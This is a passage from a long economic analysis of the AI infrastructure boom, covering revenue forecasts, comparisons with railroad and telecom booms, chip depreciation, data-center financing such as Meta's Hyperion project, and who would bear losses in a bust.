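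Superforecasters also underestimated the growth. They are the roughly 2% of participants who made consistently exceptional predictions in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion annualized in September 2026. Anthropic was at about $65 billion. In October 2025 Wu, a sceptic, put AI revenue at about $20 billion and calculated that it had to grow 100-fold to justify the expected buildout. By July 2026 the growth still needed was about 20-fold, counting the revenue of only two companies.

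Some forecasts were too high or about right. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion for the end of 2026, but even if both companies kept growing by 47% a quarter from July, they would reach only about $190 billion. For technical progress in 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median survey answer was close to the result on most benchmarks. On a hard mathematics test, for example, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

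Todd's explanation for his early mistakes applies to base rates generally. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI's recent faster progress would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. This is a sensible way to use history, and it will look very good in the year a trend breaks, but its forecasts will be too low whenever the trend continues to accelerate.

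The record is therefore decent evidence against using the growth of ordinary companies to dismiss the leading AI developers' revenue forecasts. It is weaker evidence about AI companies in general, since people discuss Anthropic and OpenAI partly because they grew. A forecaster in early 2022 would have had to assign probabilities to hundreds of AI startups without knowing which two would grow so much.

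It is even weaker evidence that forecasts of AI revenue are always too cautious. British railway investors drew that conclusion from the traffic of the early 1840s and then backed the Mania lines, which earned far less than projected. A run of low forecasts shows that forecasters were behind the trend, but it shows little about unfinished capacity.

Fast revenue growth so far doesn't test whether the samples of busts are a good guide, because a bust can begin only after a peak. Cisco's sales, for example, grew nearly 60% a year in the late 1990s, starting from about $2 billion, or roughly $4 billion in 2024 dollars. That was probably one of the nineteen or so periods in Mauboussin and Callahan's reference class with growth of 55% to 60% a year. A forecaster who predicted that growth in 1995 would have been right, but anyone who bought the shares at the end of it lost nearly 90%.

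Morningstar reports that Wu found the same thing in a group of highly valued dot-com-era companies. Their sales grew 12% a year, as investors had expected, but they still lost 80% of their value between 2000 and 2002. Investors had paid 33 times annual sales and later would pay only five. Two years of 12% growth raises sales by 25%, and 1.25 times five is about 6.3, which is 81% below 33. For the price to recover at five times sales, sales had to rise 6.6-fold, which takes about 17 years at 12% a year. The recovery actually took 18 years.

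## Revenue, chip life and spare capacity in the AI buildout

To judge whether AI will do better or worse than the base rates, an analyst also has to measure the buildout, including its size, the revenue it needs each year, and how much customers are paying.

### Size compared with earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI with earlier American booms by average yearly investment as a share of GDP. His figures changed a good deal between his March draft and his September paper. The source used here for the September figures on past booms is 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese news report on the paper.

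| Boom | March draft | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | about 1.1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | about 0.5% |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | about 1.1% |
| AI (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

AI comes first in both columns, but its lead over railroads grew from 17% to 65%. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh priced 200 gigawatts of new data centers at today's cost. In September, he added early work on another 118 gigawatts that companies would finish after 2032 and assumed construction costs would rise about 4% a year. The electrification figure also fell by half, and telecom went from last place to a tie with highways. Analysts should avoid mixing the drafts, because September's AI figure is 4.5 times the March telecom figure but only 3.3 times the September one.

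Long averages also make AI spending look larger relative to railroad spending, because the railroad years include the slump after 1873, when construction collapsed, while the AI projection covers eight years with no slump. Comparing peak years gives a different ranking. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports an estimate by the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky that railroad spending peaked at 6% of GDP and telecom at 1%, against 1.2% for AI in 2025. Ahamed's figure for American railroads in 1872 is slightly lower, at nearly 5%, and Britain's railways reached 7.3% in 1847. Hyperscaler capex in 2026 is about 2.5% of American GDP, more than twice the telecom peak but about half the railroad peak.

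*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscaler capex to stay at roughly 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, compared with 1.2% for telecom at its peak and 6.6% for the American housing boom in 2005. The asset manager Vanguard instead measures how much investment rose as a share of GDP from the start of each boom. Railroads and postwar car manufacturing gained about 1.3 percentage points by their fifth year, and telecom gained about 1.2. AI had already gained 1.1 between its third and fourth years, so by this measure the AI boom is similar in size to the others but faster.

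The ranking also depends on what counts as AI spending. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses hyperscaler capex as a proxy because every source of AI spending figures has problems of scope. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) reports that about 75% of hyperscaler capex goes to AI. Counting only that share would lower the 2026 figure from 2.5% of GDP to about 1.9%. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board instead used construction plans, and expected American data center investment to reach an annual rate of $370 billion by the middle of 2026, or about 1.2% of GDP. Their estimate leaves out what the hyperscalers build abroad and was made before the companies raised their 2026 plans.

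Epoch AI's method, which counts computer purchases above their old trend, could overestimate AI investment if some of the extra purchases have nothing to do with data centers, or underestimate it if companies are cutting other computer purchases to pay for AI.

The assumed rate of economic growth matters less. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% falls to about 3.5% if GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and to about 3% if AI raises real growth to 4% a year.

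### Adjusting for how long the assets last

These figures all treat a dollar of railroad track and a dollar of chips alike. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) separates gross capex, or total capital spending, from net capital formation, which subtracts the value that assets lose as they age (depreciation). Railroad track and steel mills depreciated over 40 to 45 years, while AI infrastructure depreciates in about five. Five years is too short for buildings and grid connections, so it is better to treat them separately from the equipment.

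Computing equipment makes up 68% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. If that equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty-five, one year of AI construction at 3.63% of GDP creates depreciation of about 0.54% of GDP a year. One year of railroad construction at 2.2% of GDP, spread over 42 years, created about 0.05%. By this measure, a year of AI construction is about ten times as large as a year of railroad construction.

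The same adjustment can also make AI look smaller. Only 32% of the spending, or about 1.2% of GDP a year, pays for long-lived assets. That is about half the railroad figure and roughly equal to the telecom figure. AI is therefore the largest of these booms for investors who need to earn their money back, but a middling one in the assets it will leave for the 2040s.

### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

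The effect of chip life is easier to see in a single project. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, of which $27.9 billion is computing equipment and $13.1 billion is buildings and power connections. Suppose the owner wants an 8% return on the investment. The calculation is the one a bank uses to set the payments on a mortgage:

yearly revenue = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return and n is the number of years the asset earns money. For equipment that lasts five years, the formula gives 25% of the cost each year, or $7.0 billion. For buildings and power connections that last twenty-five years, it gives 9.4%, or $1.2 billion. The campus must earn about $8.2 billion a year before running costs. If the whole campus lasted thirty years, it would need to earn only $3.6 billion a year.

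| Life of the equipment | Equipment, $ billion a year | Buildings and power, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| 4 years | 8.4 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 years | 7.0 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| 6 years | 6.0 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 7 years | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Losing a year of chip life adds more to the revenue the campus needs when the life is already short. Going from seven years to six adds $0.7 billion, while going from four to three adds $2.4 billion. Raising the required return from 8% to 12% with five-year chips adds $1.2 billion. Electricity matters less than either, since a campus running at full power all year would pay about $0.6 billion at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

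At $8.2 billion a year, revenue after running costs would cover the original $41 billion in five years. Britain's railways took roughly thirty years to recover their cost, but an AI campus that took even ten would have to replace its equipment before it had paid for the first set.

The table assumes that equipment earns the same amount every year. In practice, customers will probably pay less for a chip as newer ones arrive. If rents on the equipment fall by 20% a year, a campus with five-year chips has to earn $11.3 billion in its first year but only $5.3 billion in its fifth. A new campus that earns exactly $8.2 billion in its first year may therefore be on course to lose money.

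Empty racks also raise the required price. The campus would hold about 5,850 racks, so each has to earn $1.4 million a year if customers rent all of them. If customers rent 70%, each rented rack has to earn $2.0 million.

### Evidence on how long chips earn money

Companies usually depreciate AI chips over four to six years. In *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) tested lives from three to seven years and found that chip life affects the total cost of the buildout more than any other assumption. In their baseline, annual AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, and modest changes in chip life shift the cumulative total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

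A $50,000 chip depreciated evenly over five years adds $10,000 a year to its owner's expenses. If the chip stops earning money after three years, the owner has to write off the remaining $20,000.

Chips often stop earning money long before they stop working. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and each does much more computing per dollar than the last. An owner can keep an old chip running as long as its rent covers the electricity and maintenance. But many data centers have a fixed supply of power, and a newer chip could do more computing with the same power, so the owner may have good reason to replace an old chip that still covers its running costs.

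Some evidence suggests that chips last longer than critics expect. Lee and Greenbaum report that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which date from 2020 and 2022, were still high enough in 2026 to imply useful lives of five to six years or more. Owners can move older chips to less demanding work, such as answering simpler queries or generating training data. The high rents might mean that old chips keep their value, or only that AI developers were very short of capacity.

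This makes it risky to use current rents in a forecast. They are good evidence about chip life during a shortage, but a forecaster worried about overbuilding needs evidence from a glut, when customers can choose newer chips at reduced prices. Six years is a reasonable assumption if the shortage continues. If it ends, three or four years is more cautious, and the campus would need $9.6 billion to $12 billion a year instead of $7.3 billion.

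Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, estimates in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that chips last only one to three years because of rapid obsolescence and physical wear. If chips last two years, the campus would need $16.9 billion a year. The one-to-three-year estimate is hard to accept as a general rule, since customers were still renting the A100 about six years after its release.

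The life and cost of the buildings are also uncertain. Accountants usually spread the cost of a data center over about 20 years and of power equipment over 25 or more, but according to Lee and Greenbaum, developers are finding that data centers they designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next chips. Newer designs also cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with $11 million for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. At $20 million, the one-gigawatt campus would cost another $9 billion and need about $0.8 billion more revenue a year. If the buildings and power connections in the original campus lasted only ten years, it would need $0.7 billion more a year. Either change would cost the owner about as much as losing a year of chip life.

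### Do customers pay enough?

Warren and Gildea's estimate that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of today's data centers seems to contradict a much gloomier one from the research firm Gartner. Gartner estimates that owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 and will get no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

| | Warren and Gildea | Gartner |
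|---|---|---|
| Period | late 2026 and the next two years | 2025 to 2030 |
| Cost | yearly cost of data centers in service, then of those committed | all capex and financing costs, plus a 12% return |
| Revenue | AI infrastructure revenue | at most 30% of what businesses and consumers pay for AI |
| Result | 143% covered now, but revenue must grow 64% a year | 42% covered |

Warren and Gildea's two results imply that costs will rise very fast. If today's data centers cost 100 a year, revenue is 143. After two years of 64% growth, revenue would be 385. If that just covers the data centers companies have committed to, the yearly cost of those data centers will be almost four times that of today's.

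Forecasts of whether revenue can keep up depend on which company's growth rate an analyst uses. Tunguz gives recent growth of 37% a year for Amazon's cloud business, 43% for Microsoft's and 82% for Google's. After two years, AI infrastructure revenue would cover 76% of the cost if it grew 43% a year, and 123% if it grew 82% a year. These businesses also sell ordinary cloud computing, so their AI revenue is probably growing faster than the totals. Tunguz calculates that revenue has to grow 55% a year for five years, from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion, which is about what the world now spends each year on enterprise software.

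The 143% also leaves a smaller margin than it seems to, because most AI equipment is new. In the example of the campus whose rents fall by 20% a year, first-year revenue has to be 37% higher than it would with steady rents. Young data centers that earn 143% of an average year's cost may therefore be earning little more than they need. Warren and Gildea do not say in their summary whether their yearly cost includes a return for investors, which would also affect the margin.

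Gartner's gap of $4.9 trillion depends heavily on the 2030 cutoff. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capex worldwide from 2025 to 2030, with nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and close to $2 trillion in 2030. The required $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than the capex, so Gartner appears to assume that owners must recover almost all of their spending by the end of 2030. But a data center that opens in 2030 can earn money for years afterwards.

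The gap is much smaller if owners recover each asset's cost over its life. Suppose capex is $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then rises steadily to $1.9 trillion in 2030, for a total that matches Gartner's. Assume each year's assets start earning in the middle of that year, and investors require Gartner's 12% return. Assume also that 68% of the money buys equipment lasting five years and the rest buys assets lasting twenty-five. Owners would then need about $4.1 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, plus roughly $0.3 trillion for electricity. That is about $0.8 trillion more than Gartner's $3.6 trillion. With three-year chips, the shortfall is about $1.6 trillion.

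Even by this calculation, the investment may not pay off, because more than half of what owners must earn on these assets would have to come from customers in the 2030s, when rents may be much lower. Gartner is right that investors will have to wait. It expects owners to reach a 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032, and estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030.

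Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030 and allocates no more than 30% of AI revenue to data centers. The data centers' $3.6 trillion is 30% of $12 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion is presumably the revenue of 2030 alone. A 40% share would give data center owners $4.8 trillion and remove the $0.8 trillion shortfall. Gartner's total probably also omits revenue that companies earn by using AI without selling it, as Meta does when it uses AI to choose advertisements.

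Some of the revenue that data centers collect today comes from investors. OpenAI was expected to spend $17 billion more cash than it brought in during 2026, and part of its spending goes to the companies that rent it computing power. Suppose a developer earns $10 from its users, raises $8 from investors and spends $15 on computing. The data center owner reports $15 of revenue, but only $10 of it came from AI users. Warren and Gildea's measure probably counts all $15. Gartner starts from the $10, so it is a better guide to how much revenue will remain if investors stop funding developers.

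The two estimates are therefore compatible, because today's data centers can have enough revenue even if the much larger number planned for 2030 do not. The forecast depends mostly on how fast revenue grows, how long chips last, and whether companies spend the $7.5 trillion.

### Spare capacity and abandoned projects

There is little sign of surplus AI capacity so far, but the evidence is indirect because the hyperscalers do not regularly publish how heavily their AI chips are used. The strong rents on old chips are consistent with Microsoft's account of demand exceeding supply. Electricity use is a poor substitute for utilization data. Van Nieuwerburgh describes AI campuses that draw close to full power around the clock, but a chip uses as much power on its owner's experiments as on a paying customer's work.

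A shortage today is also weak evidence of a shortage in 2028. In March 2026, American data centers had a capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and companies were building another 36. Finishing those alone would raise capacity by more than 70%, before counting newer plans or better chips. A surplus can follow a shortage quickly, as it did on the Swiss internet link that Odlyzko studied.

Order backlogs are less reliable than they look. Some are customer contracts, like the ones that support Oracle's forecast, and their value depends on whether the customer can pay. During a shortage, customers may also order more than they need in case a supplier falls short. Other backlogs are the builders' own orders for equipment. Warren and Gildea point out that companies can cancel chip orders before delivery. A company that cancels in time pays only for the building and power connections.

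Companies can also drop a project before construction begins. Brandsaas and colleagues tracked American data center projects from 2003 to 2025 and found that developers abandoned about 33% of them during planning and few after construction began. The typical project spent about a year in planning.

Announced plans came to over $1 trillion in the fall of 2025. If developers dropped a third of that spending, about $670 billion would remain. This estimate is rough because the 33% is a share of projects rather than dollars, and developers may drop very large campuses at a different rate than the small data centers that make up most of the history. The rate could also rise sharply in a downturn. British railway companies never built about 46% of the mileage that Parliament authorized from 1844 to 1848, but they still built far too much.

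Existing plans mostly determine data center investment for about a year ahead. After that, investment depends on how many new projects companies announce. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated that American data center investment in 2027 would be about $360 billion if new plans fell to a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and $930 billion if the pace doubled. A forecast for 2027 or later is therefore largely a guess about what executives will decide, and they could choose to build less before much spare capacity appears.

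Delays can also reduce a surplus by keeping capacity off the market, though at a cost to the owners. Lee and Greenbaum think shortages of power, labor and equipment will mostly slow the buildout without shrinking it. They worry more that many projects could stall at once, which could lead investors to doubt demand as well and cut spending.

### What a crash would leave behind

Railways, power stations and fiber all ruined many investors and went on serving everybody else. Kshirsagar doubts that this will be true of AI.

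Part of Kshirsagar's argument concerns how long chips last. Companies were still using railroad track from the 1880s in the 1920s, power plants from the 1920s lasted forty to fifty years, and much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use. When the builders failed, other companies got assets with decades of life left. Kshirsagar expects that after an AI crash in 2027, a heavily indebted data center full of two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have the cash to keep buying current chips, so new companies could not compete with them using the older ones.

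The other part is about who collects the gains. A railroad charged by weight and distance and could not take a share of a farmer's better harvest. Electric utilities and telecom carriers were in a similar position, and regulators limited what railroads and utilities could charge. AI companies charge by use, and no regulator sets their rates. They can also see which of their customers' products are succeeding and launch competing ones. Kshirsagar concedes that this might earn the hyperscalers enough to justify their investment. In that case investors would do better than in past booms, and the rest of the economy would get a smaller share of the gains.

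Buildings and power connections outlast the chips and make up about a third of the cost, or $13 billion of a $41 billion campus. Power is probably the most valuable part, because getting a large grid connection can take several years, and a later owner could use it to power new chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection implies that companies will spend about 1.2% of GDP a year on these long-lived assets, roughly the same share as all spending in the telecom boom. The AI buildout may leave fewer lasting assets per dollar than the railroads did, but spending is so high that the total could still be large.

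Some of these assets will be less useful than they look. A data hall that cannot cool the next generation of chips would need expensive changes, and a remote campus suited to training AI models may be too far from cities for services that need quick responses. Either could still run older chips or less urgent work.

Kshirsagar also probably underestimates the value of the leftover chips. Suppose a buyer pays 20% of the original cost for a failed campus's equipment, which has three years of life left. To earn 8%, the buyer needs about $2.2 billion a year from it, compared with the $7.0 billion the first owner needed. Businesses would benefit from cheap computing for those three years, though the older chips would use more electricity for the same work. That benefit would be much shorter than the decades of cheap transport that followed the railroad failures.

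His claim that owners will capture most of the gains depends on weak competition, but the hyperscalers and neoclouds compete for many of the same customers, so a glut would probably push prices down. He also describes AI developers as junior partners of the hyperscalers, which is harder to defend now that investors have valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, as they did in November 2026.

Kshirsagar qualifies this argument by pointing to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. These models do not wear out, and a company could keep using one after its developer had failed. The company would still need chips to run the model, but it could rent them from whichever owner charged least. No single AI company could raise the price of the model or withdraw it.

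## Who would bear the losses on AI infrastructure

When a buyer gets a failed campus's equipment for 20% of its original cost, the campus's financing contracts determine who loses much of the remaining 80%. Railroad receiverships, the collapse of Insull's holding companies and the telecom bankruptcies each divided losses differently, and AI infrastructure now uses similar kinds of financing.

A few years ago, the hyperscalers would have borne the losses themselves, because they paid for data centers out of their own profits. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describe the move from cash flow to debt. The companies leading the AI boom had long borrowed much less than other American firms, but they turned to debt because their capex had grown larger than their free cash flow and selling new shares would be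 slow and expensive.

In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's November review of financial stability. AI's share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from under 6% to about 31% over the same period.

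### Heavily indebted buildings with lightly indebted tenants

In a leased data center, the landlord usually provides the building and power connections, and the tenant brings its own computing equipment. At the 200-megawatt campus, the equipment costs $5.6 billion and the building and power cost $2.6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that lenders often finance 70% to 80% of the cost of the physical assets, as they do for other large property projects. At 75%, the landlord borrows $1.95 billion and puts in $650 million of its own. The tenant, a hyperscaler, pays cash for the equipment.

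Debt is then 75% of the cost of the building but only 24% of the cost of the whole campus. The hyperscaler reports none of this debt because the landlord is the borrower, but the lenders still depend on the hyperscaler, whose rent repays the loan. If the building loses a quarter of its value, the landlord loses its entire stake.

Under accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability only once the lease has begun, and usually only for the years it has firmly committed to. A hyperscaler that has signed leases on ten unfinished data centers therefore discloses them in the notes to its accounts but does not yet record them as liabilities.

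Estimates of these obligations differ because they cover different companies and commitments. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) report the Federal Reserve's figures, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's.

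| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' lease commitments | $970 billion, including $660 billion off balance sheet | Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Balance-sheet debt of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | over $800 billion | Federal Reserve, reported by EconoTimes |
| Leases, contracts and guarantees of seven technology companies that are not balance-sheet debt | about $3 trillion | Federal Reserve, reported by Lichtenberg |
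| Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | over $4 trillion | Bank of England, reported by Morningstar |
| Debt issued through project structures such as special-purpose vehicles | about $1.4 trillion | Van Nieuwerburgh, reported by 许 |

The Federal Reserve's two figures add up to $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's total. The rows overlap heavily, so an analyst should not add them all together. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the $4 trillion is not a loss. A company that signs a $10 billion lease gets the use of a building, and loses money only to the extent that the building turns out to be worth less to it than the rent.

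### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta is developing Hyperion, a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana, at a cost of about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt would put the cost at $82 billion. The $30 billion is lower presumably because it covers only buildings and power. At his prices, the computing equipment would cost roughly another $56 billion.

Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors. Beignet is "bankruptcy remote", meaning its assets and debts are legally separate from Meta's. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, even though debt was about 90% of the project's value. Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at the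 end of 2025, with equity measured at book value.

Meta will be the only tenant and has signed five consecutive four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At the end of each lease, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The owners would then offer whatever Meta gave up for sale, and Meta would have to pay the difference if it sold for less than a minimum value set in the contract. This residual value guarantee lets the lenders treat a four-year lease much like a twenty-year one.

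The cost of leaving can be estimated roughly. Repaying $27 billion in equal yearly amounts over the twenty years, at the bonds' 6.58% yield, takes about $2.5 billion a year. 许 reports that project income covers debt payments about 1.15 times, which implies rent of about $2.8 billion a year. The table, in billions of dollars, uses invented sale prices and assumes that the guaranteed minimum always equals the remaining debt, though the real schedule may differ.

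| Meta leaves in | Debt remaining | Meta pays if the campus sells for $15 billion | Meta pays if it sells for $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24 | 9 | 18 |
| 2037 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| 2041 | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| 2045 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

In 2033 Meta could renew for about $11 billion of rent over four years, or pay between $9 billion and $18 billion to leave. Leaving early would save it little unless the campus still had a decent market value. Meta's shareholders would pay for an early exit. Blue Owl would probably lose its $2.5 billion, because a sale that only repaid the debt would leave nothing for the owners. The bondholders would lose money only if Meta could not honor the guarantee.

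Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability, because it may not renew the leases and may never have to pay the guarantee. Yet it must either renew or pay unless it leaves and the campus sells for more than the minimum. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a form of regulatory arbitrage.

He estimates that Beignet's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta covers this extra interest through higher rent. He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it like a software company, and heavy debt and capex could lower its share price. For that to be true, investors would have to overlook obligations that the press has described in detail. Part of the $5 billion may instead pay for the option to leave every four years, which is valuable because nobody knows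 what a data center will need in 2037.

### Hyperscalers and model developers

Shareholders of the hyperscalers would bear losses first, since their companies bought most of the chips. Based on the figures given earlier, the five companies' capex for 2025 and 2026 comes to almost $1.2 trillion. If three-quarters of that went to AI, and 68% of the AI spending bought equipment, they would own about $600 billion of AI equipment. Writing off half would cost about $300 billion, less than half of what their operations are likely to bring in this year. Shareholders would lose money, but the write-off alone would not bankrupt any of the larger companies.

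Model developers are much less able to absorb losses. They generally lack the credit ratings that lenders want, so they rent computing power from hyperscalers and benefit indirectly from the hyperscalers' credit. Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists OpenAI's commitments in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. They include $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, a neocloud. These four total $610 billion, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was probably $35 billion to $54 billion in July.

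Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in its November 2026 securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue would exceed that after one more quarter of growth at its recent pace, but it would not cover the payments if growth stopped now.

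Shareholders in the developers, who since November 19 have included Anthropic's public shareholders, could lose almost everything in a bust. The developers' suppliers would have poor claims too. If a developer failed, Oracle or Microsoft would be left with an unpaid bill, some software and a data center that needs another tenant, whereas bondholders of a failed railroad were left with track.

### Neoclouds, landlords and chip makers

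Neoclouds borrow against their chips and have no older business to support them, which makes them the closest match to the telecom carriers of 2001. A neocloud that bought $1 billion of chips with a five-year, $700 million loan at 10% and failed after two years would still owe about $460 million. If the chips then sold for 20% of their original price, the lenders would recover $200 million, or 44 cents on the dollar. Faisal reports that CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. At that price, investors already consider a default quite possible.

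Chip makers can end up with part of this loss. According to 樊, makers of AI chips often guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as collateral. If the maker in the example had guaranteed $400 million, it would pay the lenders $200 million, and they would recover 87% of their loan. The guarantee would cost the maker most during a glut, when its sales were also falling. Chip makers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. As with Lucent's loans to Winstar, Nvidia could lose sales and much of the value of its investment at the same time if OpenAI did poorly.

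Data center landlords could lose income when leases expire. Hyperscalers own some of their data centers and rent the rest, so if they needed less space they would probably keep their own buildings full and let leases lapse. Landlords have often borrowed most of the cost of their buildings, and a campus designed for one tenant is hard to rent to another. The risk also shows in landlords' share prices, which used to move about 0.5% when the market moved 1% and now move about 1%, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

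Data centers were nearly full in 2026, which helps their landlords. In a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh sets out the optimistic case that vacancies are at record lows and nobody is building without knowing who will occupy the space. Most of the fiber companies had no such tenants lined up. But a signed tenant protects a landlord less if it depends on the revenue of the same two or three developers as every other tenant.

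### Private credit, insurers, pension funds and banks

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans until borrowers repay them. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds' lending to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of the funds' loans, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts much more, about $800 billion for 2025 to 2028, probably because its forecast covers data-center projects as well as AI companies.

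About 5% of the average fund's loans are to AI companies, so losing half of those loans would cost it 2.5% of its portfolio. But only about one fund in five lends to AI companies. If the average includes the funds that don't, the funds that do have around 25% of their money in AI, and losing half of it would cost them 12.5%.

Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices, meanwhile, reflect expectations of exceptional profits. The researchers conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. Both groups could be right if AI companies were safe and fast-growing, but few people would call them safe. Great uncertainty about a company's growth can justify a high share price, as in the dot-com example,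 but it should make lenders charge more, because they share the losses if the company fails and earn only interest if it succeeds.

Insurers and pension funds buy long-dated bonds like those Beignet issued because they have to make payments decades from now. Van Nieuwerburgh told Markus' Academy that little is known about who holds the risk. If pension funds and insurers hold it, ordinary households would bear the losses through their pensions and policies, whereas wealthier households would bear them if private credit funds hold it. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve considers leverage at life insurers historically high, which would leave them less room to absorb losses on bonds.

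Banks, as well as private credit funds, hold much of this debt. EconoTimes reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities involved in AI. A 5% loss on that exposure would be about $50 billion. 许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of the $1.4 trillion of debt in project structures. Some banks are trying to reduce their exposure, and Faisal writes that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI loans to other investors. Such sales move the risk to buyers who may know less about it.

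### Power customers and taxpayers

The grid connections and related equipment for the 183 gigawatts Van Nieuwerburgh projects would cost about $370 billion at his prices, not counting new power stations. Data center developers pay some of this directly. When a utility pays first, it expects to recover the money through electricity prices.

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion to connect a one-gigawatt campus and recovers $200 million a year from it. The campus closes after five years, and the state commission lets the utility recover the $200 million a year from its one million other customers instead. Each then pays $200 more a year. The commission can prevent this by requiring the campus to sign a long contract with a minimum payment, as Insull did with the Lake Street Elevated, and to post collateral in case its owner cannot pay.

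Taxpayers already bear some of the risk, even without a bailout. Many states and localities exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, the exemption on $5.6 billion of equipment costs the public $336 million whether or not the campus makes money, and the owner can claim it again when it replaces the chips. The federal deduction for new equipment also saves the owner about $1.2 billion in tax immediately, and the government recovers that money only if the campus earns enough to be taxed.

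Myers West goes further and says that a rescue of the industry is arguably already under way, and that the public bears the downside even if AI succeeds, through higher prices and lost jobs. Her list of OpenAI's contracts is useful, but tax breaks fall well short of a rescue, and many other industries receive them. The historical cases also give her claim little support, since taxpayers did not have to rescue Britain's railways, the telecom carriers or the dot-coms. A rescue would become much more likely if losses threatened large banks or life insurers.

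### Would the losses stop with shareholders?

Optimists expect a bust to reduce the hyperscalers' earnings without disrupting the financial system. The companies would write off some chips, cut their spending and report a few bad years, much as Cisco did. Aldasoro and colleagues gave this view some support in January 2026, when they judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

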